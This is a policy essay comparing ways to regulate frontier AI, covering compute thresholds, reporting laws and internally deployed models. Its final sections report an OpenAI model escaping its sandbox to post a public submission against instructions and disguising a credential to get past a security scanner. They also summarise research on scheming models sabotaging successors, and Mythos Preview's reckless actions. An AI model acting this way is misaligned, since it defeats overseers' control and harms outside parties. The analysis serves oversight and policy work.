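In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as an initial filter. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer knows the figure before training, can measure it fairly easily, and would find it hard to evade a threshold because the benefits of a large training run are difficult to get any other way. Outsiders can check the figure against records of chip use. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules fall mostly on companies that can afford to comply. Heim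 and Koessler would use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what safety measures a model needs.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones because developers have found better data and methods. A developer can also improve a finished model greatly by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer, and this adds little to the training total. She thought the thresholds then in force relied on predicting what a model of a given size will be able to do more accurately than anyone can. If governments must use thresholds, she would prefer that they adjust them as the field changes and combine them with other measures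 of risk.

The developments since then have mostly made Hooker's objections stronger:

- Efficiency: DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of late 2024, with a third of the computation that would have brought it over the EU line.
- Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers: in January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had used its reasoning model R1 to make a 32-billion-parameter model that beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. Under the EU guidelines, the developer of a distilled model doesn't have to count the computation that went into training the larger one.
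- Reinforcement learning: Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than the weaker GPT-4.5, because it had put more of its effort into post-training.

A developer that trains a model on another model's answers must still count the compute used to generate those answers and to train any existing model it started from, which narrows the distillation gap. But if it buys the answers from another company, it can only guess how much compute was used to generate them.

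All three laws count reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, but it makes the total compute harder to predict. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training, the first large training run. If the developer in the example did the same, its total would roughly double, to 1.9 × 10^26. A company can decide to do this months after its first estimate, and outsiders can no longer work out the total from the sizes of the model and its training data.

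None of the laws counts the computation a customer uses to run the model, either. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, Claude Mythos Preview got further the longer it ran, with no change in its training compute.

Even so, the compute filter would probably have worked in the cases that most worried governments in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the industry's biggest users of computing power, and their leading models are almost certainly above all of these thresholds. Officials could at least have used compute to identify which company to ask.

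Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker's criticism is most damaging to a law that imposes expensive duties above a compute threshold, because a harmless model above it then costs its developer a lot, while a dangerous one just below it is exempt. If the only duty is to send a notice, an unnecessary report does little harm. The law would still miss dangerous models below the threshold, and lowering it only partly solves that problem. To catch V3, the EU would have had to set the threshold at about 3 × 10^24.

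### Other ways to draw the line

| Criterion | What it catches | What it misses | Can a developer know before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models that took a very large training run | Efficient, distilled and cheaply modified models | Yes, though later training can change the answer |
| Revenue | Established companies | Rich laboratories that sell little | Yes, from last year's accounts |
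| Tested capability | Dangerous models of any size | Models nobody tests, and abilities the tests fail to bring out | No |
| Position relative to the frontier | The leading models of the moment | Dangerous models that others have overtaken | Only if it knows the size of the largest run |
| Size of the company's AI spending | Everything a large developer does, including work it never releases | Small developers with cheap methods | Yes, from its budget |

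#### Revenue

California and New York use both compute and revenue. A developer must first reach 10^26 operations of training compute, and it then counts as "large" if its revenue was over $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York includes affiliates' revenue, so a big company can't avoid the rule by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

The sales threshold is meant to spare start-ups, but a company's sales have little to do with how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would be outside the stricter rules, however capable its model was. A fast-growing company would also be outside them until the January after the year in which its sales passed $500 million. Under the New York State Senate's text, smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but the clause on civil penalties mentions only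 large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a small developer that failed to report one.

The threshold also doesn't cover a large company whose model stays below 10^26. A technology group with $100 billion in sales could make an efficient model of V3's size without becoming a frontier developer.

#### Tested capability

If the worry is that a model can help someone make a weapon, the most direct rule would cover any model that can do so. This is the only criterion in the table that could cover a small distilled model because of what the model can do.

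The weakness of a capability rule is that nobody knows whether it applies until someone has trained the model and tested it competently. Developers can forecast a model's abilities, and the European Commission accepts predicted benchmark scores from a developer arguing that its model is not at the frontier. But a forecast can miss a specific ability, such as the hacking skill that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview only by testing. A capability rule also gives developers a reason not to test too thoroughly, the same problem that Kolt and colleagues saw in badly designed reporting requirements.

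Capability makes more sense as a second step. A developer above the compute threshold, or one that finds something alarming in a smaller model, would have to report its test results. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is a version of this, but the Commission can only designate a model it has heard about. According to LexisNexis, the Commission also gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority for 2026.

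#### Position relative to the frontier

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning studied an alternative that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected this rule to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly steady.

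But suppose the largest run so far is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The line is then at 5 × 10^25, and the model in the example is above it. If a rival trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the line moves up to 2 × 10^26 and the example model falls below it, even with its extra reinforcement learning. The model's capabilities haven't changed, so if it could help someone make a weapon before, it still can, and more people may be using it by now.

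Developers would also have trouble applying the rule, because companies rarely reveal the size of their largest training runs. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish the resulting threshold every few months. But it would need those figures from the leading developers, so it would have to decide who they were before it could use the rule.

EU law already uses a relative standard. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says it expects this level to rise over time. A model above the 10^25 threshold is only presumed to meet the standard, so its developer can ask for an exemption if the model has fallen well behind the frontier. This makes it less urgent to update an old threshold, but it also lets a model leave the scheme because other models have improved.

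#### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to frontier AI companies rather than to particular models. The law could define these companies by something like their total annual spending on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, such as how it guards its weights and research secrets and how it uses its own models before release. The government would learn little about these practices from deciding whether a particular version of a model has crossed the 10^26 threshold.

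This suits reporting quite well. A company knows its budget before it trains anything, and it would not have to work out whether further reinforcement learning had brought an old model under the rules. Distilling a large model into a smaller one inside the company would make no difference, since the same rules would cover both. The government would have a short list of companies and could ask each about everything it was building.

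The main objection is that the next dangerous model may come from a company that isn't on the list. DeepSeek was little known outside the industry before its models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. A spending rule might have missed DeepSeek, as the EU's compute threshold would have, and such a rule would certainly miss a small group that retrained an open-weight model. Spending is also easier to disguise than computation. A conglomerate can book AI research under another division, and a start-up may get chips from an investor at a price that doesn't reflect their value. A law could count spending by affiliates, as New York does with revenue, but officials would still need access to the companies' accounts.

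A government can combine these criteria. New York uses both compute and revenue, and its large developers register as companies rather than registering each model. A law could keep every company above a set level of AI spending on a permanent list and use a compute threshold to identify newcomers. But neither rule would cover someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing the safeguards from another company's published model.

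## Self-reporting: what is filed and when

Reporting laws differ in what a developer must file, with whom and when. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission, sometimes before it has finished training the model. In California, it publishes a report on its own website when it releases the model, where state officials and the public can read it. The United States also had a national reporting rule for about fifteen months.

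### The American rule of 2023

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to report their models, so he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies about the industries that national defence depends on.

The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and the smaller biological models mentioned earlier. A company developing one had to tell the federal government about its training, who held its weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify the exact content or form of the reports. It left those details to later rules.

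The Commerce Department took almost a year to propose reporting rules. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft that would have required companies to report every quarter on any qualifying training run they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. This could have given officials months of warning. But a run on 50,000 modern chips may take only six or seven weeks, so a company that decided on one just after a filing date could have finished it before the next.

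The bureau ran a pilot survey of companies in 2024. Early that year, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety test results. The government did not publish the answers, so outsiders can't tell how informative they were or whether officials used them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its draft. The next month xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates is above the 10^26 threshold. xAI must have done most of the training while the order was in force, so it should have reported it, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

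### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's reporting duty is set by statute, so a new Commission president could not quickly cancel it. *Article 52* of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the Act's standard for "high-impact capabilities", or after the provider knows that it will.

For most models, the second of these dates comes earlier. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that developers allocate computing power in advance and can therefore know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Commission's guidelines say explicitly that a notice may be due before training is complete.

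The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section estimates a total of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP before starting, so the two-week notice period begins with the estimate. If the developer made no estimate, the model would still pass 10^25 FLOP on the fifth day of its 45-day run, and the notice would be due on about the nineteenth. Either way, the Commission should hear of the model almost four weeks before the main training run ends, and well before any release.

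The notice under Article 52 must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For a model above the compute threshold, that is mainly the compute figure. The article does not require a release date, a description of the safeguards or any test of whether the model can write attack code.

Developers of open-weight models also have to notify if their models pose systemic risk. The European Commission exempts some free and open-source models from other duties, but not from this one.

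#### Contesting the classification

A provider that wants an exemption for a model above the threshold can include its arguments in the notice. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them, and the model keeps its classification.

If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider must instead wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new, detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. At the 2026 pace of AI development, the model may be well behind the frontier by then.

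#### The list of models

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one or how many notices it has received.

Without both, outsiders can't check how well the duty works. Anyone could compare an official list with Epoch AI's data to see which models were missing. Some gaps would be legitimate, because not every developer sells in Europe, and EUbusiness notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into line with the Act.

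#### The Model Report

The Commission later gets a fuller account of a model if the provider has signed the EU's code of practice. Signatories write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the provider handles severe risks in general, and then a Model Report on each systemic-risk model. The Model Report describes the model, the risks the provider looked for, the test results, the safeguards, and the provider's reasons for considering release acceptable. According to the European Commission's list of expected documents, providers that haven't signed must instead report how they intend to comply with the Act.

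Signatories must send the EU AI Office the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market. Under the code, a company acting in good faith may send it up to 15 working days late if it first sends a shorter interim report. The AI Office might therefore not receive the full test results until three weeks after the release.

#### Enforcement

The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview during that year, when the Commission could only ask the company to cooperate.

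Since August 2026, a provider that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, far more than any fine in the American state laws. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

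### Reports at release in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a "transparency report" before or when a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an older one. Deploying a model means making it available to outsiders. A developer does not have to file anything under the law when it plans a model.

Every frontier developer must publish basic details such as the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach.

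A small frontier developer could satisfy California's rule with a page of product information. It would not have to discuss its model's dangers, even though the model might be as dangerous as a large company's.

Developers may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In California they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. They don't have to send the full version to the state, so Cal OES learns from a release report only what anyone can read online. For a model with strong hacking abilities, the redacted parts may well be the ones the state's cybersecurity staff most need. Cal OES does receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but on a separate schedule.

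Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview contains far more than SB 53 requires. The law is more useful against companies that would rather publish less or that publish false information, since large developers can face penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a similar federal report and fix the problem with redactions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

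The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and classify their developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. The bill would include some well-funded laboratories that California and New York treat as small, but not a laboratory with no revenue, because a developer must meet both conditions.

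The release report would contain much the same information as California's. The important difference is that a developer that redacted anything from the public version would have to send the complete report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The bill would also let a developer delay publishing its report if, for security reasons, it deploys a model only to selected customers under confidentiality obligations. The developer would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the day of that deployment. Under this rule, a developer in Anthropic's position with Mythos Preview could have briefed the government in full without telling attackers what the model could do. The government would still have had no right to a release report in the weeks when only Anthropic's staff were using the model, although the bill separately requires large developers to send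 regular summaries of risks from internal use.

It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving weapons assistance that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer that found its model was very effective at spreading political falsehoods would not have to report that under this heading.

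Any violation of the reporting duties could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation, so a report 60 days late could cost up to $60 million. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could sue. Large developers would also have to register, and independent organisations would check very large developers at least every six months.

One clause would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, which looks like a mistake. If developers learned to build dangerous models with a tenth of today's compute, as DeepSeek's efficiency suggests they might, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

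*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its prospects are uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

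Then the Republicans lost the House. Democrats will take over the committee in January 2027, with Frank Pallone the likely chairman, according to Keith (2026) in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so a member will have to reintroduce this one.

Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to Politico's reporting as summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement.

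### What to tell whom

All these rules have to specify who gets which information. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed how to divide the information among recipients, and their proposal is still more detailed than any of the laws.

| Information | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, computing power, data, expected uses | Governments only |
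| Risks and harms | Safety test results, accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Governments, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, security standards, customer screening | Governments, other developers, independent experts |

Under the proposal, the government would receive a list of the cloud providers and data centres used to train any model with possible uses in hacking, and a statement of whether the developer intends the model for offensive operations. For biology, it would receive a list of all the biological data in the training set. The recipients would include experts on pathogens or computer security who can tell officials what the results mean.

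Other developers would receive safety information only if they contributed their own. A company that discovered a new way to get around safeguards could warn its rivals and would get their warnings in return. None of the laws described here sets up such an exchange. Companies can read each other's public reports, but those leave out whatever the company that wrote them chose to redact.

The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap in places. For example, a method for making a model follow its developer's intentions reduces risk but also improves the product. The developer would call the method a trade secret, even though a rival would call it safety information.

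### Objections to reporting

Kolt and colleagues respond to the objection about trade secrets by arguing that commercially sensitive information should go only to governments, and that a company could choose which agencies see its most dangerous findings. An accident report sent to other companies could describe how someone misused the model and leave out how the developer built it.

The objection is much stronger against publication than against confidential filing. Developers have good reasons to keep the report California requires vague because everyone can read it, even though California's rule looks more open than the EU's. Confidential files could be stolen, and an office holding every leading company's test results on weapons and hacking would be an obvious target for spies. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to restrict incident and internal-risk reports to staff who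 need them, but this would protect the reports only if the computers storing them were secure.

The duties now in force are manageable for companies. An EU notice mostly requires a number that the developer already needs to plan its training. A Model Report takes much more work, but a company that can afford such a large training run can afford to write one, and most of the leading companies already produce something similar. Overlap between laws is more annoying. From January 2027, a large developer that releases one model in Europe and the United States will owe a report to the AI Office and public reports under two state laws, each with slightly different definitions, though it could probably reuse most of the text.

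Kolt and colleagues suggest "safe harbours" to address the risk of lawsuits. These would protect a company from liability arising from its participation in reporting, as some environmental and financial rules do. This seems reasonable if the protection covers only the act of reporting and the company remains responsible for any accident it reports.

To protect a company's reputation, they propose removing its name before passing its report to other developers. They concede that readers may still guess the source from the tests described. Readers usually would, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

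A company may file a report that is wrong or incomplete. Kolt and colleagues propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and would let approved auditors help detect it. But a Model Report can't give officials the results of tests that the company decided not to run.

### When to report

Kolt and colleagues left the timing of reports open. They asked whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after release, or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk, and whether governments should receive reports at a different time from everyone else.

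The existing laws require reports at very different times. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example finalizes the plan on 1 January, trains from April to mid-May, finds in June that the model is very good at hacking, and releases it on 1 September. The EU notice would be due by 15 January and California's report on 1 September.

In January the Commission would learn that the company was planning a very large model. Officials could then arrange access for testers, ask the company about its plans, or check that the agency has enough staff for the summer. But they couldn't warn hospitals or banks about a hacking ability that nobody had discovered yet. The company might also cancel the run or double the computation with reinforcement learning. By September everybody would know about the ability, including criminals, who might get to use the model on the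 same day.

In this example, a report would be most useful to a government in June, when the company knows about the danger and the public can't yet use the model. None of the release reports or notices above would reach a government then. An American agency might learn something from the regular summaries of internal-use risk, depending on when the next one was due.

A law could require developers to report a dangerous ability as soon as they find it, but that alone would again discourage testing, so it would be better to add a fixed reporting deadline. For example, every developer above the threshold could be required to send the government its test results 30 days before release, whatever they showed. The report would also show whether a developer had tested very little.

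A company made to wait 30 days could lose its lead, since OpenAI announced its own hacking model within about two weeks of Mythos Preview. But the wait would overlap with testing that careful developers do anyway, so it would mostly delay companies that rush their tests. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a 30-day rule need not have delayed the announcement if the main tests were finished by 8 March.

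The EU already has most of this system, with a short notice early on and a detailed report at release. It would only have to move the Model Report a few weeks earlier. In the United States, an early notice would be new, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not include one.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft rule, 2024 (never final) | Training above 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months | Every quarter | Commerce Department | Training activity, then answers to the department's questions | $10,000 or a year in prison under the Defense Production Act |
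| EU notification | Model meets the systemic-risk standard, or provider knows it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Evidence that the model meets the standard | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Model Report, for code signatories | Putting a systemic-risk model on the market | By that date, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report | EU AI Office | Risks, tests, safeguards, reasons for release | No separate fine under the code; the Act's fines apply to the duties behind it |
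| California transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public | Product facts; large developers add risk assessments | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York transparency report, from 2027 | As in California | Before or at deployment | The public | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
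| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public, with any redacted parts going to the Under Secretary | Product facts, risk assessments and results | $1 million per violation per day |

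## Models used only inside the company

Reports due at release don't cover a model that only its developer's staff can use, even though it may already be doing serious work. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read and change the company's private code, start training runs and give work to other models. A customer using a chatbot can't do any of this on the company's servers.

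The case of Claude Mythos Preview shows how a report made at release can miss problems that arose during internal use. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic wrote that its staff came to use the model quite broadly, often with more freedom to act and fewer checks than earlier models had. In rare cases it took reckless steps to finish a difficult task. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the 24-hour review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The model was much better behaved by the time Anthropic announced it in April. Anthropic chose to describe the earlier versions too, but another developer could leave them out and still describe the finished model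 truthfully.

### How long the period lasts

Developers rarely publish the date their staff first used a model. Among recent models, only Mythos Preview has exact public dates for both the start and the end of the period when it was used only inside the company.

| Model | First internal use | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About six months before release | March 2023 | About six months |
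| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | During late-stage training, no date given | February 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | 42 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Before release, no date given | 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Before release, no date given | 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's long-running model | By about 20 May 2026 | Still internal on 20 July 2026 | At least two months |

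The entries for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from system cards cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during training, and more staff adopted the model over time. Internal use may not have had a single start date, so a law that required developers to report that date would have to define it.

These figures are too few to show a trend. GPT-4 stayed inside OpenAI for about four times as long as Mythos Preview did inside Anthropic, so the period may be getting shorter. But a short period can matter more when models improve quickly. *When Intelligence Builds Itself*, Boston Global Forum's summary of figures from Anthropic, puts the success rate of the company's AI on its hardest coding tasks at about 76% in May 2026, up about 50 percentage points in six months. At a steady rate, it would rise by between 11 and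 12 points in 42 days.

### The case for watching internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for paying attention to the period when a model is used only inside the company. Most of its authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and think some may never be released.

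They argue that a company that was ahead would have good reason to keep its best model private and use it to get further ahead. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive staff an AI company has. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers might suddenly have the equivalent of millions, which could be worth far more to it than the income from selling access to the model. Selling access would also let competitors use the model.

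Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is a "scheming" model, which secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a model helped build its successor, it could put back doors in the new model or sabotage the safety research meant to catch it. The second is that a company whose AI improved very quickly in private could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. In the worst case, a small group could use that power to overthrow an elected government.

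They want companies to test for scheming before staff start using a model, limit who can use it, and set up a board to oversee its use. The company would write a system card before internal use began and send it to selected government agencies, along with its test results and rules for staff. Companies and officials would also prepare emergency plans together. The public would get only an outline, partly because details of a secret model could make competitors hurry. They address their recommendations to companies, which might get government help with security or electricity in return.

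Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had little direct evidence. Besides GPT-4, they cite Voice Engine, an OpenAI speech model finished in late 2022 that reached the public in early 2024. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* likewise warns that the most capable systems could become invisible to policymakers. This has not clearly happened yet, since Anthropic announced even Mythos Preview. But the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because a company keeping a model private for commercial advantage would be unlikely to announce it.

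### Objections to reporting internal models

One objection is that companies would have far too much to report. Kwon and Casper describe how staff can retrain an internal model on company data, connect it to new tools and split it into variants for different jobs, without keeping the fixed versions that paying customers expect. Separate notices for every change would overwhelm the office that received them, and most would describe models the company had already replaced.

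A government could avoid this by covering companies instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, and questioning each company at regular intervals. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also favours this approach in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) because, it says, a system's abilities now come from a combination of the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power it runs on.

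Kwon and Casper discuss other triggers. A duty could begin when the company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with weaker safeguards. These triggers would match the danger quite well, but officials would depend on the company to tell them when one had occurred. A limit on the total computation used to run an unreported model would be easier to check, though a harmless model doing a lot of routine work could exceed it.

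The other objection is that spies could target the information companies report. This risk is greater than for other confidential filings because an unreleased model may be more valuable than anything on the market. Companies also worry about leaks through public-records laws. Kwon and Casper answer that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle secrets of this kind, although doing so for AI would require secure facilities and expert staff.

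Officials also don't need the things a thief would most want, such as the weights or the training code. If a foreign intelligence service saw a report that a model exists and is good at hacking, it would still learn which company to attack. This risk is a good reason to keep the report short and limit who can read it, but a weaker reason to have no report, because the model is a target anyway and competition already tempts companies to skimp on protecting it.

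### What California and New York require

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover internal use explicitly, in nearly identical terms. Each requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review its assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so the word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results.

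Large developers must also send confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to Cal OES in California and, from 2027, to DIGIT in New York. Kwon and Casper describe both duties as quarterly. According to National Law Review, New York's current guidance gives developers 30 days after each calendar quarter ends to send the summary, though a developer can agree on another reasonable schedule with DIGIT in writing. DIGIT should therefore receive the first summaries under the standard schedule by the end of April 2027.

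The developer has to send the state only a summary, not the test results behind it, the methods or the logs of what the model did. Neither law gives officials an independent way to check the summary. In California, Cal OES or the state Attorney General may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. DIGIT may share its reports with other government bodies, including New York's Attorney General. An expert at CAISI could therefore read a report, but only if a state official forwarded it.

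Quarterly reporting can also be slow. Staff began using Mythos Preview in the quarter that ended on 31 March. If New York's schedule had applied, the summary for that quarter would have been due on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced the model publicly. A model that staff first used on 1 January could go unreported for 119 days.

Developers also have some discretion between filings. Under both laws, the company's own framework sets out when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company treats each change as minor, it doesn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary.

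### Whether the EU's AI Act applies before release

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer has not put on the market. For general-purpose models, the Act's main clause on scope mentions only placing them on the market. For AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, the clause also covers "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supply for a company's "own use".

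Under a recital of the Act, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A coding assistant connected to a company's private code would be such a system, so Kwon and Casper think most working internal models would come under the Act. Pistillo, whose analysis they rely on, calls this an open question.

The argument that the Act doesn't cover internal models relies on two exceptions. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. It also excludes systems that a company built and uses only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read both exceptions narrowly. In their view, a system that staff rely on for daily work is already in service, and speeding up the next commercial model isn't purely scientific research. A developer could reply that writing the next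 model's training code is development, so the first exception covers it.

EU law most clearly applies when a company uses its system inside the EU. If all the users are in California, the Commission would need another argument for applying it, such as one based on where people use the system's output.

The dispute became practical in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

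Even if the official is right, the Commission can act only after something has gone wrong. It also remains unclear whether the rules cover a model that staff use for ordinary work and that never escapes.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But they have to submit a detailed Model Report only when the model goes on the market. Until then, the AI Office mainly has each company's general safety framework, which doesn't describe what a particular internal model can do.

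### The pause OpenAI disclosed in July 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, that it had stopped its staff from using an unreleased model after several incidents. It had built the model to work on its own for very long periods. About two months before this disclosure, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

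One incident involved a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told its model to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the competition's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment, got out and made the submission. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

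In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. It wrote in its comments and reasoning that this was to get past the scanner.

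OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, so the company wrote new ones based on the incidents. It also trained the model to keep following instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post, so the public heard about the pause after it was over. OpenAI did not mention telling any government.

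The rules would have treated the episode quite differently:

| Rule | Who would have heard | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, internal-use summary | Cal OES | At the next quarterly filing, if OpenAI's risk assessment covered the episode |
| California, incident report | Cal OES | Within 15 days, if it was a "critical safety incident" |
| New York, had the law been in force | DIGIT | Within 72 hours for a critical safety incident; otherwise in a summary due by 30 July |
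| EU code of practice, for signatories | AI Office | After a serious incident, such as a major cybersecurity breach |
| US federal law | Nobody | No duty |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | No duty |

What OpenAI had to file depends largely on whether the incidents were serious enough. National Law Review notes that a malfunction doesn't automatically count as a critical safety incident in New York. An unwanted entry in a coding competition probably wouldn't count. The disguised credential comes closer, because the model was evading a security control. OpenAI would have made the first judgement itself, and if it decided that neither incident qualified, it would have had only a quarterly summary left to file. New York could have received its summary ten days after the public post.

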